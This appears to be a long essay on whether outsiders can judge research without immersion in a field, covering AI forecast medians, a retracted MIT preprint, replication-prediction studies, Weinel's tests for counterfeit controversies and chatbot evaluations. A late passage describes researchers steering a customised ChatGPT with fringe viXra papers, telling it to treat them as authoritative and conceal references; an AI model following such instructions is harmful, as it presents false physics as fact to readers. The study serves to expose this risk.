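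A forecaster's most likely year for AGI can be much earlier than their median year. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%, and the forecaster is 80% sure that AGI will not arrive in 2027.

The medians also kept changing. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists those of Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland.

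| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The group published the list because newspapers had got the story wrong. *Inc* ran the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", and the *Guardian* and the *Daily Mirror* also implied that the group had been confident about a date. Several papers, including the *Independent* and the *Washington Post*, compared Kokotajlo's old most likely year with a new figure of a different kind. His median had moved by about two and a half years, but the shift looks like three and a half when counted from the title year. Some papers also attributed the forecast on the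 group's website to Kokotajlo, although it used Lifland's assumptions.

These were content errors. The 2028 median had been public since the launch, and the website said whose assumptions it used. But Lifland and colleagues admit they had not displayed their old medians very prominently, and they have since changed the website to show Kokotajlo's forecast first. They could also have chosen a title without a year in it.

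The statistical model behind the dates was harder for an outsider to judge. One critic argued on a forum that the scenario had spread widely because it combined a compelling story with research that only seemed rigorous. Lifland moved his median back two years in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model. A reporter impressed by the technical appendices could not have learned other forecasters' views from them, but some of those forecasters were sharing their views publicly.

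Kokotajlo said in November 2025 that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the story. In February 2026, he and Lifland graded its predictions for 2025 on the group's blog, AI Futures Project. They announced their next forecast that April, writing, "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" A later forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved their expected dates slightly earlier. Readers who took the January headlines as a retreat from short timelines soon had an outdated view of the group's forecasts.

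### Corridor talk in public

Physicists told Collins what they thought of Weber's last paper without publishing their opinions, but people who argue about AI risk often publish theirs. In the November 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky said that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, was one of the few people trying to have foundational ideas, and that the ideas were "all wrong". He said that Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, would get "far too little done far too late", yet he also called Olah exceptional in the field. Collins says outsiders cannot get this sort of judgement from the literature, but anyone can find these examples with a search engine. 1a3orn's audit of the biology citations was also a public post.

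This seriously weakens the claim that reading cannot reveal what insiders think. But an outsider still has to find the right comment and know how much weight to give its author. After "Death with Dignity", one regular reader thanked Yudkowsky's colleague for three points and said they would have prevented a lot of confusion if MIRI had made them earlier. The colleague replied that MIRI had made similar points in public several times. Yudkowsky's opinion of Christiano is also only one insider's view.

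Much of the discussion also stays private. In the 2016 survey, a fifth of respondents said contact with other members was part of their everyday lives, and about a tenth belonged to a private group. Most respondents only read the forum, so both shares are probably much higher among researchers. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he wanted to work with trusted people on machine learning projects "that aren't going to be published". One member remembers a lot of face-to-face discussion about what had gone wrong at the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation close to the forum, but no written account. Laboratory staff can also discuss unpublished results on internal channels.

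Readers could have avoided the mistakes about "Death with Dignity" and *AI 2027* without access to private conversations, because the explanation of the post and the original medians were both public. A forum's record is less useful when moderators delete parts of it, as happened with the basilisk, when Yudkowsky removed members' written objections.

These cases can't show that private knowledge seldom matters. People usually discover that an outsider has misjudged a post's standing when an insider says so in public. If insiders share their opinion only in an office or a group chat, the mistake goes unnoticed.

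Private conversation can also affect public forecasts. In August 2025, Kokotajlo recommended a written forecast by another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, and gave his own median beside it. The two had talked about timelines the day before, but readers could at least follow Greenblatt's written argument. Lifland's median moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024. He says he forgets why, but thinks it was at least partly because he had been spending time around people who expected AGI sooner.

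## When are insiders the worse judges?

Anyone who learns to judge as insiders do will also pick up their mistakes. Collins (2018) accepts this in *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?*. He defines an expert as a socialised member of a specialist group, and adds that such a person can still be wrong. His examples of specialisms range from astronomy to astrology. A reporter who spent two years among astrologers would learn which horoscopes astrologers respect, but not whether horoscopes are accurate.

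### A preprint that economists admired

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a preprint titled *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. He wrote that a large American firm had given an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists in its research laboratory in three waves, starting in May 2022, and had chosen at random which teams got it first. The tool suggested recipes for new compounds, and the scientists decided which ones to test. He reported that teams with the tool discovered 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and made 17% more product prototypes than teams still waiting for it. He also reported that the best scientists nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little.

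Daron Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel prize, called the work "fantastic", and David Autor, another leading MIT economist, said he was "floored". Dugan and Lahart report in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* that someone cited the paper in testimony to Congress the month it appeared, and that *Nature* highlighted it a few weeks later. The European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service also referred to it, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

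The doubts that led to an investigation came from outside economics. On 5 January 2025 Charles Elkan, a computer scientist in San Diego who had led machine-learning teams at Amazon, emailed Autor and Acemoglu. He thought the tool sounded too good for 2022. He knew of only two American materials companies with that many scientists, 3M and Corning, and he couldn't see why either would keep quiet about such a success. The two professors looked into it and took the case to MIT's disciplinary committee in February. On 16 May MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and had asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn.

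MIT has not published what its committee found. Toner-Rodgers told other students that the data were real and that he had faked only the agreement to use them. But Corning and 3M told Dugan and Lahart that neither company had run the experiment or shared data with him.

Economists asked about the paper in December 2024 would have called it excellent, so knowing its reputation would have made the mistake worse. Close reading might have helped a little. One appendix table marked an estimate of 0.195, with a standard error of 0.105, as significant at the 1% level. The estimate is 1.86 times its standard error, but significance at that level requires about 2.6 times. Honest authors also make errors like this, though.

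The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a blog post by a materials scientist, lists stronger warning signs. Few companies spread their research so evenly over such different materials, and an economics student had apparently made a comparison of crystal structures that specialists find hard, without explaining how. But the blogger wrote this after MIT's announcement, and admits that he or she saw the original news coverage, found the result unsurprising and didn't open the paper. A computational materials physicist who wrote *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted* had also taken the paper at face value.

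Collins could reply that the economists were the wrong insiders, because the paper was about a materials laboratory and they study labour markets. This reply has some merit, since Robert Palgrave, a chemist and critic of exaggerated claims about AI and new materials, was sceptical when the preprint came out because it is difficult to define how novel a material is. But a reporter would have had to guess that a chemist should assess an economics paper.

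The reply also leaves out how the insiders came to trust the paper. The gravitational-wave physicists judged results partly by the prestige of the university and their faith in a former partner's honesty, and both considerations favoured Toner-Rodgers. Dugan and Lahart describe a department whose members took one another's integrity for granted. These shortcuts save insiders a lot of time, but they also protect anyone who abuses the trust. In this case the protection was brief, as Autor and Acemoglu acted on an outsider's email and MIT disowned the paper about six months after it appeared.

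### Neural networks before 2012

Insiders may also dismiss work that turns out to be right. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections cannot compute some simple functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Networks with more layers can, and by the late 1980s researchers had a popular method for training them. Interest then faded again because rival methods were easier to train and had tidier mathematics. In the early 2000s, many machine learning researchers thought neural networks were a dead end.

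In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in an annual contest to label photographs. Each program could make five guesses per picture. Theirs missed the right label 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Within a few years almost everyone in the area had switched to neural networks.

An outsider who adopted the field's general opinion in 2005 would therefore have backed the wrong methods. One who read the papers might have done slightly better, since Yann LeCun and his colleagues had published results on their networks, which were already reading cheques for American banks. But the sceptics had reasons for doubt, because the winning network needed more than a million labelled photographs and fast graphics chips, and the networks people could train before then often did no better than their rivals.

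Hinton and LeCun were also insiders, with decades of work behind them. Someone who had only read the literature would have had to pick their camp from among several that promised just as much. The episode counts against trusting the majority of a field, but it gives no reason to think such a reader would have found the right minority.

### Forecasts that were too low

AI experts seem to have been too cautious again. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It asks similar questions of members of the public and of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about world events. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute concluded from recent benchmark scores that its median expert was substantially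 underestimating progress. Experts and superforecasters had both raised their expectations of AI's impact by the time of its April and May 2026 survey, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

This would favour outsiders only if they had done better, but the public did not. In the panel's 2025 rounds, the public generally expected slower progress than the experts, so if the experts' forecasts were too low, the public's were usually further off. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts in those rounds and tended to expect less progress where they differed. The AGI forecasts in the 2026 survey can't yet be scored, but the superforecasters' median year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050, both assuming AGI arrives this century.

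The panel is also a loose test of Collins's idea. Many of its members don't build AI systems, and a person may know which benchmarks the field respects without being able to predict next year's scores.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested researchers on their own topics. Twenty-five researchers in language processing, five for each of five topics, read descriptions of pairs of competing ideas, such as two ways of making long texts easier for a model to handle, and predicted which idea in each pair had scored better in published experiments. The groups' majority votes were right on 22 of the 45 pairs, about what coin tosses would give. Counting only the best performer on each topic, picked afterwards, raised accuracy to just 60%.

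Wen and colleagues report that individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time. Each expert's vote counts toward that majority, so even five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority about 69% of the time. The experts therefore had hardly any common view of which ideas would work, so they had not all made the same mistake.

A language model did better than the humans. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search for related papers. It got 29 of the 45 pairs right, seven more than the humans, and 77% of a full set of 1,585 that no human attempted. The seven-pair lead may be partly luck, but the result on the larger set is hard to dismiss. The model's accuracy barely fell when the researchers added the name of a famous laboratory to the description of the losing idea.

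The program had no access to what researchers say to each other at conferences, so its score is some evidence against the view that good judgement about research comes only from talk. But it was predicting which method would get the higher score, which is the kind of result that papers report. Collins says readers can't recover whether other researchers believe a paper, and papers don't report that.

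### Can laypeople tell which studies will hold up?

Psychologists have better evidence on lay readers, because they have repeated many of their own experiments. *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers, 2020) used 27 well-known studies that other teams had already tried to repeat. Fourteen had replicated, meaning the new team found the effect again. The 233 participants, none of whom had a doctorate in psychology, read a short description of each study and guessed whether it had replicated.

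They were right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for someone who answered "yes" to every study. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn’t Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*, some participants also saw each study's Bayes factor, a number that compares how well the data fit the claimed effect with how well they fit no effect, along with a plain label such as "moderate evidence". Those participants were right 67% of the time.

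People judged studies most accurately when they agreed with one another. According to Bayesian Spectacles' *Preprint*, a summary of the research, nine of the ten studies they trusted most had replicated, and none of the four they trusted least had. They were split on the other 13, of which five had replicated. The one highly trusted study that failed to replicate claimed that people feel worse after comparing themselves with someone respected and well liked, which sounds like common sense.

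Experts are not far ahead. In four earlier projects, researchers predicting whether studies would replicate were right 66% of the time on average in surveys, and 73% when they traded bets on the outcome. The studies were not all the same, so the comparison with the 67% is rough.

But the lay participants had not read any papers, only descriptions that Hoogeveen and her colleagues had rewritten in everyday language. In *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2022) gave 405 online workers abstracts and experimental descriptions in their original wording, from a total of 89 psychology papers.

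The workers read carefully, and 92% of their answers gave the correct number of participants in the study. Yet on average they gave each of the 89 studies a better than 50% chance of replicating, when only 36 had replicated. They could not rank the studies either. The studies they rated more likely to replicate had replicated slightly less often, though this could be chance.

These readers understood much of the text but could not tell which results to believe, which is close to what Collins would predict. However, Wang and colleagues had removed the results sections because they thought the statistics would be too hard for laypeople, and this left out the kind of information that had helped most in the earlier experiment. A reporter with the whole paper could use that information if she were able to interpret it.

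Outsiders can probably judge psychology research more easily than AI research, because everyone has spent a lifetime around other people and can ask whether a claim about them sounds plausible. Few people have any feeling for whether a change to a model's training will improve it, and judging by Wen's experts, specialists don't have much either. Replication also tests only whether a result is true, so a layperson who guessed every replication correctly might still have no idea what psychologists thought of the studies.

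### Money, careers and loyalty

Insiders can be biased in ways that outsiders may not be. A researcher at an AI company may own part of it. A professor may have spent ten years on a method that a new paper makes obsolete, and a student who needs a reference won't tell a reporter that her supervisor's results are weak. People who think a subject is worthless seldom make a career in it, so a reporter who asks specialists about AI risk hears mostly from those who think it matters, as was the case with gravitational waves.

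Interests don't always explain what insiders do, though. Dugan and Lahart point out that Toner-Rodgers's results suited neither of his famous admirers, because Autor hoped that AI would narrow the gap between workers and Acemoglu doubted that it would make them much more productive. Outsiders have causes too, as Brink did. Rivals in a field can expose one another's weak results, so a reporter who talks to more than one camp has some protection. She has less when all the insiders she asks would gain from the same answer, like the three chief executives whose forecasts von der Leyen's officials relied on.

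Most outsiders must get the insiders' view from a go-between, and philosophers disagree about who is qualified to be one. Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, complain that Collins puts activists, sociologists, critics and journalists on the same level as some science administrators, which makes the category less useful. An editor can't safely rely on her science correspondent for a field's judgement without knowing how well the correspondent has absorbed it. Collins treats immersion as a matter of degree, which partly answers the complaint. He measures it with tests like the one in which he answered physicists' questions, but newsrooms are unlikely to run such tests.

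In *A pluralistic approach to interactional expertise* (2014), Kathryn Plaisance and Eric Kennedy argue that Collins and Evans define interactional expertise too narrowly when they test whether someone can pass for a specialist. They would include a wider range of people who can work usefully with specialists. This seems the better standard for journalism, since a reporter needs to ask good questions and understand the answers but doesn't need to pass for a physicist. However, reporters can also more easily persuade themselves that they meet this standard.

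### How much of a hearing?

Collins still thinks that a field's consensus is the best technical advice for an urgent decision, even though it will sometimes be wrong. An invented example shows why he could be right. Suppose specialists have dismissed 1,000 papers, of which 20 are correct. A careful lay reader finds 18 of those 20 convincing, but also half of the 980 wrong ones, so fewer than 4% of the 508 papers that convince her are correct. If she overruled the specialists whenever a paper convinced her, she would correct 18 of their mistakes but make 490 new ones.

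Mistakes have different consequences when the decision is about what to study. Gradowski (2024), in *Fringe Theories*, argues that scientists harm their own work by refusing to take unorthodox ideas seriously. Her main example is continental drift. Geologists ridiculed its supporters for much of the first half of the twentieth century and began to celebrate them after 1967. Geologists themselves say the delay held back work on earthquakes and volcanoes. At a minimum, Gradowski wants scientists not to interfere with people who pursue such theories. Collins could easily agree, because he never suggested that anyone should have stopped Weber.

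Gradowski also wants scientists to look for the most charitable version of even the wildest theory, including theories from members of the public. This is much harder to accept. One of the physicists who ignored Clapham admitted that he might be missing an Einstein, but specialists already have more good papers than they can read. Continental drift is also an example chosen after the theory had succeeded. To judge how useful it is to hear out fringe theories, we would need to count the ones that were heard and led nowhere.

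She mentions that the supporters of nonviral theories of AIDS included Nobel laureates, so ignorance can't be the only reason people hold such views. But the harm such theories do depends on who takes them seriously. A few laboratories could have tested them with little harm to anyone else, but when Mbeki's government took them seriously, it helped to justify withholding a drug.

The philosopher Neil Levy makes a similar distinction about private reading in *Do your own research!* (2022). He argues that laypeople who investigate an expert subject to find out who is right are likely to end up knowing less, because they may abandon a true belief when they meet a bad argument they can't answer. He sees value in reading to understand a subject, provided the reader doesn't expect to overturn the experts. This advice is sensible for vaccines but less useful for a week-old AI preprint, on which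 there may be no expert view to accept.

### The activists who began with the papers

In the late 1980s, people with AIDS in New York and San Francisco began studying the medical literature because they were dying and research was slow. Most had no scientific training. Mark Harrington, a writer and member of the protest group ACT UP, started by listing the words he would have to learn, and the list grew into a glossary for other members. The sociologist Steven Epstein tells this story in *Impure Science* (1996).

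The activists soon criticized how researchers tested drugs. Researchers preferred "clean" trials, in which patients took no other medicines and a comparison group received a placebo. The activists knew that desperate patients secretly took other drugs, and that some shared their pills so that everyone would get at least some of the real drug. A trial that seemed rigorous could therefore produce unclear results. Some government statisticians agreed. By the early 1990s, activists sat on committees of the federal network that ran the trials.

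They got there partly by reading, but they also went to conferences, found sympathetic doctors to explain things, and argued face to face with officials. They also knew how patients behaved during trials, which researchers needed to know and couldn't learn from a journal. But they would have had trouble starting those conversations if they couldn't follow a paper, so for them reading was a first step towards immersion.

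Brink read about AZT just as diligently but never took the next step, because he treated every specialist's objection as a sign of ignorance or corruption. Some of the activists let the evidence change their minds. Many had pressed regulators to approve drugs quickly based on improved blood counts. Then the Concorde trial found that AZT could raise those counts without extending patients' lives. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which Harrington had helped found, asked for a large trial of a new AIDS drug before regulators approved it.

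Other activists were furious because they still wanted drugs as fast as possible. Epstein describes a growing distance between members who had learned the science and those who had not. Some of those who had not thought their experts had started to think like the researchers.

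## What can stand in for immersion in the field?

Mark Harrington and his fellow activists needed years to get from a list of medical words to seats on federal committees. A reporter with an afternoon, or an official with a month, needs a quicker method. They could apply a checklist, rely on the judgement of people who already know the field, or ask a language model. There is some evidence on each, but very little of it comes from people trying to judge how seriously a field takes a particular paper.

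### Weinel's four tests

Weinel's *Counterfeit Scientific Controversies in Science Policy Contexts* (2008) offers officials a checklist for telling a genuine scientific controversy from a counterfeit one, which looks like a dispute among experts although the relevant experts are not divided. In his hypothetical example, he wakes up convinced that kiwi fruit causes lung cancer, perhaps through fibres inhaled from the skin, and sends out a press release. Newspapers find heavy kiwi eaters with lung cancer, campaigners demand a ban, and cancer specialists deny the link. Weinel uses four tests to explain why no sensible government would stop importing kiwis in response.

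1. Continuity with science: the people making the claim must intend to keep as much of existing science as they can, even if the claim is revolutionary.
2. Expertise: whoever started the dispute must know the subject, from long contact with specialists or from long practice.
3. Research: someone must have done systematic work that supports the claim, such as an experiment, a set of controlled observations or a theoretical paper.
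4. Live argument: specialists must still be arguing about the claim. It fails if they have already settled the matter, or if they never took the claim seriously enough to argue.

If a dispute fails any of these tests, Weinel calls it counterfeit and thinks policymakers should ignore it. He doesn't claim the tests show who is right in a genuine controversy. He also applies them only to policy, and would have been happy for researchers to keep studying Wakefield's suspicion about the MMR vaccine.

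Some cases are easy to judge. In 2000 South Africa's health minister sent provincial health departments a book chapter claiming that the Illuminati, aliens and the CIA had created HIV. That claim fails on continuity. Wakefield passes on expertise but fails on research, because he and his co-authors wrote in the *Lancet* that they "did not prove an association" with the MMR vaccine.

The table applies the tests to three harder cases. Weinel classified the AZT dispute himself, but the other two columns extend his method to papers he did not discuss.

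| Test | Weber and Radak's paper on gamma-ray bursts, 1996 | Papers against AZT for pregnant women, 1999 | Apple's puzzle paper, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity with science | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Expertise | Pass: Weber founded the field | Fail if Mbeki started the dispute, pass if medical researchers did | Pass |
| Research | Pass: they compared 80 bursts with the records of Weber's bars | Pass on the drug's toxicity, but almost nothing on whether a short course does more harm than good | Pass |
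| Live argument | Fail, though a reader could not tell from print | Fail: trials had answered the question | Pass: researchers were arguing in public within days |
| Result | Counterfeit | Counterfeit | Genuine |

An outsider with a library card could have completed the first three rows for Weber's paper. The last test is harder because nobody had replied to the paper, and that silence could mean several things. Weinel says this test requires an overview of the literature, either from an expert in the field or from a systematic review, which collects and weighs all the studies on a question. A review would not have helped with Weber's paper, since nobody else had published on the question. So the reader has to find an expert, and can use the checklist only to work out what to ask.

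Published papers can also make a settled dispute look open. In the early 1990s Weber lobbied members of Congress against paying for LIGO, telling them that his cheap aluminium bars were already sensitive enough, so LIGO's supporters had reason to worry about politicians being misled. He could cite his 1984 calculation and the supernova paper of 1989, and his opponents could cite a refutation by Leonid Grischuk in *Physical Review D* in 1992. An official who found papers on both sides would naturally have concluded that physicists were divided. According to Weinel, physicists had already rejected Weber's claim at conferences in the 1980s, and Grischuk's paper was really meant to end the controversy in Congress. Weinel adds that the earlier argument left no traces in print. This seems too strong, because physicists had published several replies to Weber's similar claim about neutrinos in 1986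 and 1987.

The AZT result depends on who counts as the originator. Weinel chooses Mbeki, who had no training in the subject and only brief contact with specialists. Brink would choose the doctors and pharmacologists who wrote the papers, who would pass the test. The test for research gives a firmer answer. Weinel found that none of the papers Brink cited against giving AZT to pregnant women concluded that the drug's risks outweighed its benefits. He found only one peer-reviewed paper that rejected the drug for every use. An outsider could have learned this by reading the papers' conclusions, so on this point Mbeki's error was again one of content.

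The claim Apple's researchers made in their paper, that certain models fail on puzzles above a certain size, passes all four tests. A columnist who used the paper to make the different claim that AI cannot reason would probably fail on expertise and research. The checklist also doesn't protect against a paper that nobody disputes. Economists admired Toner-Rodgers's preprint on materials scientists in December 2024, so it caused no controversy among them.

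Weinel admits that no rule contains instructions for applying it, and he hopes only for rules that "go wrong less often and in less damaging ways". His checklist meets that standard in medicine, where systematic reviews are common, but it is weaker for a week-old AI preprint.

### Asking insiders

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson could choose between two experts who disagree, which is a harder problem than Weinel's. In Weinel's summary, Goldman suggests considering the experts' arguments, interests and track records, how many other experts agree with each of them, and what third parties think of their expertise. A reporter can ask about most of these by telephone.

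When specialists agree, she needs to call only a few of them. Any of the ten physicists who answered Collins would have told her to ignore Clapham's paper. If nine specialists in ten dismiss a paper and she calls three at random, there is a 97% chance that at least two of them will dismiss it. But if the field is evenly split, there is a one in four chance that all three will agree (2 × ½ × ½ × ½), and she will think she has found a consensus. This mistake is more likely if the first person she calls suggests the other two. Asking each of them to name the opponent they most respect would help.

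What she asks also matters. Specialists who have no time to referee a preprint may still be willing to say whether they would read it, cite it or build on it, which is roughly what Collins asked his physicists.

The Science Media Centre, an independent press office for science that opened in London in 2002, does some of this asking on reporters' behalf. Its staff send new papers to scientists, often before publication, and pass their comments on to newsrooms. This gets expert opinion to a reporter before her deadline, but the staff choose whom to approach, so in a divided field they influence which camp she hears from. The scientists know that newspapers may print their names, so few would be as blunt as the referee who called the 1978 acoustics paper "a silly polemic." The service works best when a journal releases papers to the press in advance, but AI researchers can post a preprint at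 any hour without telling anyone. Nobody seems to have tested whether reporters who use such comments judge a paper's standing better than those who don't.

### Reviews and revisions

Outsiders can sometimes read what specialists wrote for one another. The conference ICLR posts its reviews, the authors' replies and the final decisions on a website called OpenReview, even for rejected papers. A reader might learn there that a new method beat only weak alternatives, and could then check whether the authors had an answer. This would have been hard to see in the paper, so reading the reviews can prevent some errors that outsiders would otherwise keep making.

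The scores are less useful than the comments, since reviewers often disagree and scoring habits vary by topic. ICLR also hides authors' names from reviewers, which is fairer to unknown researchers but makes a review unlikely to mention a group's history of results that did not hold up. Reviews usually appear months after a preprint has been in the news.

Later changes to a paper also leave a public record. arXiv keeps earlier versions, so anyone can compare the two versions of Apple's paper and see that the impossible puzzles are gone. The page for Toner-Rodgers's preprint now shows that it has been withdrawn. Neither the revision nor the withdrawal notice existed in the week when most people first heard about these papers.

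### Lateral reading

Some education researchers recommend lateral reading, which means finding out what other people say about a source before studying the source itself. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew described it in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), after watching ten professional fact checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge unfamiliar websites. One task compared the main American association of paediatricians with a small group that had broken away from it. All ten fact checkers recognised the main association as the more reliable source, but only five historians and five students did. The historians tended to read the pages closely, while the fact checkers soon left them to search for information about the two organisations.

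Folco Panizza and colleagues (2022), in *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science*, ran two online experiments in which 5,387 people judged whether social media posts about science were valid. A pop-up message recommending fact checkers' techniques made people more likely to use them, but improved their accuracy only when they did not know the source of the post.

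Searching online can also mislead people. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2024), Kevin Aslett and colleagues asked some people to search online before judging recent news articles. Those who searched were 19% more likely to rate a false article as true. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sites.

None of these studies asked people to judge a research paper, but the result on searching suggests how lateral reading might fail with a new preprint, when a search finds mostly the authors' announcement and news stories based on it. Someone who looked up Toner-Rodgers's paper in its first month would have found a Nobel prize winner praising it. Lateral reading should work better once critics have had time to write. On GPT-6 Astra's launch day, someone searching for other accounts of its 99.9% score could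 have found ARC Prize's lower one.

### What a chatbot has not heard

A person can now ask a chatbot instead of telephoning a physicist. Collins thinks this is a poor substitute, for much the same reason that he distrusts reading. He and Simon Thorne, a computer scientist, argue that a small group of specialists first sorts out a new scientific claim in conversation, and that written agreement comes later. A language model learns mainly from writing, so it should do well on settled science and badly on work that specialists are still discussing. Collins and Thorne tested both predictions in April 2025.

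As an example of settled science, Collins and Thorne asked a panel of chatbots whether vaccines cause autism. Every one said no, and most mentioned Wakefield's discredited study. They expected this, because the scientific literature overwhelmingly supports that answer.

To pose a new problem, Collins and Thorne changed a famous puzzle. In the original, a game show contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one holds a car and the others hold goats. The host opens one of the other two boxes to reveal a goat and offers the contestant a swap. Swapping raises the chance of winning the car from one third to two thirds. Their version is set after an apocalypse, when a goat might be worth more than a car. All 20 models they tried recommended swapping without considering that the contestant might want the goat. All ten people whose answers they counted did consider it.

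The gap is striking, though slightly smaller than it looks. Collins and Thorne received 14 human replies and set four aside, two because they gave no reasons and two because the respondents got stuck on the original puzzle. One of the replies without reasons was a plain "yes", which was also the models' advice. The models are also old now. Collins and Thorne predicted that later ones would probably solve the puzzle after people had discussed it in print, and said that this would show only that the models had absorbed what people wrote. Their explanation is therefore hard to test without new, unpublished puzzles.

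More importantly, a puzzle about goats doesn't measure whether a model can tell which papers a field ignores. Collins and Thorne reprint the eight criteria physicists used to dismiss Clapham's paper, and argue that models have no access to the conversations behind them. But they didn't give the models the paper and ask how physicists would treat it. They concede that a model might "stumble on" similar criteria from written sources alone, for example by picking up the difference between arXiv and viXra. Much simpler software could already do something like this, since arXiv's screening program would have flagged Clapham's paper from its wording.

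### A chatbot built on fringe papers

Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, showed how easily someone could make a chatbot give bad answers about physics. Their two subjects were gravitational waves and the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. Physicists can measure the constant very precisely, but no accepted theory predicts its value.

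For each subject, two physicists on the team picked ten papers from viXra, which took about ten hours. Their colleagues uploaded the papers to a customised version of ChatGPT running GPT-5.1 and instructed it to treat them as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. They didn't retrain the model, and anyone with access to ChatGPT's customisation tools could have done the same.

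The physicists then put 11 questions to the customised chatbots and to ordinary ChatGPT, and each physicist marked the answers out of ten. Ordinary ChatGPT averaged 7.9 and never scored below 6, while the customised versions scored between 0 and 2. Two of the customised versions wrote fluently and in detail. One answered that the fine-structure constant can be derived from the best way to pack spheres together, a claim for which physicists know of no basis. The other answered that LIGO's signals are real but are better understood as changes in the vacuum than as ripples in space-time.

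These results show that people can steer a model into presenting fringe physics as fact, which matters if a political party or a company does this. They don't show that an ordinary model misjudges a paper's standing, because the customised chatbots were instructed to ignore mainstream physics. If anything, ordinary ChatGPT's marks are reassuring, but the 11 questions covered well-established physics, so the marks don't show that it could judge a doubtful new paper.

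Collins and colleagues believe that lay readers would have been fooled, though they did not test any. They say the non-physicists on their own team could not have told the difference without help. One of the full answers they published names its sources by author and year, beginning with "Koshy (2016)", despite the instruction about references. A reader used to lateral reading could have searched for those names or asked a second chatbot the same question.

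They also report some informal trials with ordinary models, which come closer to testing insiders' judgement. In one, they told the models that LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses spiralling together with a neutron star of ten solar masses, and asked for a write-up for a physics journal. Only one or two models pointed out that neutron stars can't be heavier than about two and a half Suns. None pointed out that such a heavy pair would produce waves too low in frequency for LIGO to detect.

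A gravitational-wave physicist would have stopped at the first sentence. But the models were told the detection was a fact and asked to write it up, so they may have accepted a false premise that they could have spotted if asked to check it. The limit on a neutron star's mass is also in textbooks, so missing it is a failure to read critically and is weak evidence about whether a model needs to hear physicists talk.

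### Can a model tell which research will work?

The model that outperformed human experts at predicting research results in Wen and colleagues' experiment had been specially trained on past results. This training raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the full test set from about 52% to 77%. Other leading models did no better than GPT-4.1 without this training, even when they could search for related papers, so a reporter could not have got the same help from an ordinary chatbot at the time.

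On a sample of 600 pairs, giving untrained GPT-4.1 the abstracts of related papers lowered its accuracy from 42% to 39%, while giving it summaries of the full papers raised it to 53%. Abstracts made the model favour older ideas. These percentages are low partly because Wen and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer as wrong if it changed, so random guessing would score 25%. The trained system scored 63.6% on unpublished ideas, so its accuracy did not come only from memorised results.

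A follow-up suggests that the skill doesn't need a very large model. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a small one on more than 10,000 pairs of ideas about language processing. It was right on 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which had no such training. On subjects such as speech synthesis and the properties of molecules, the small models fell below 50%, about level with GPT-5. On Wen's test pairs, the best small model scored 67.5%, less than Wen's own trained system. That small model's explanations would have taught a reporter little, because it often gave poor reasons for its choices, such as that one idea was more recent, even when the descriptions contained no dates.

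Newer models can do some of this without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), five recent models predicted how 269 proposed changes to machine learning programs would affect the programs' scores. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82% of the time about whether a change would help or hurt, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results. It did very well on a task about abusive comments and much worse on one about recognising dog breeds. All five models underestimated large effects. For half of the proposals, Bansal and colleagues had requested changes that would worsen the score, and these may be easier to recognise than changes that were meant to help but failed. They did not compare the models with human experts.

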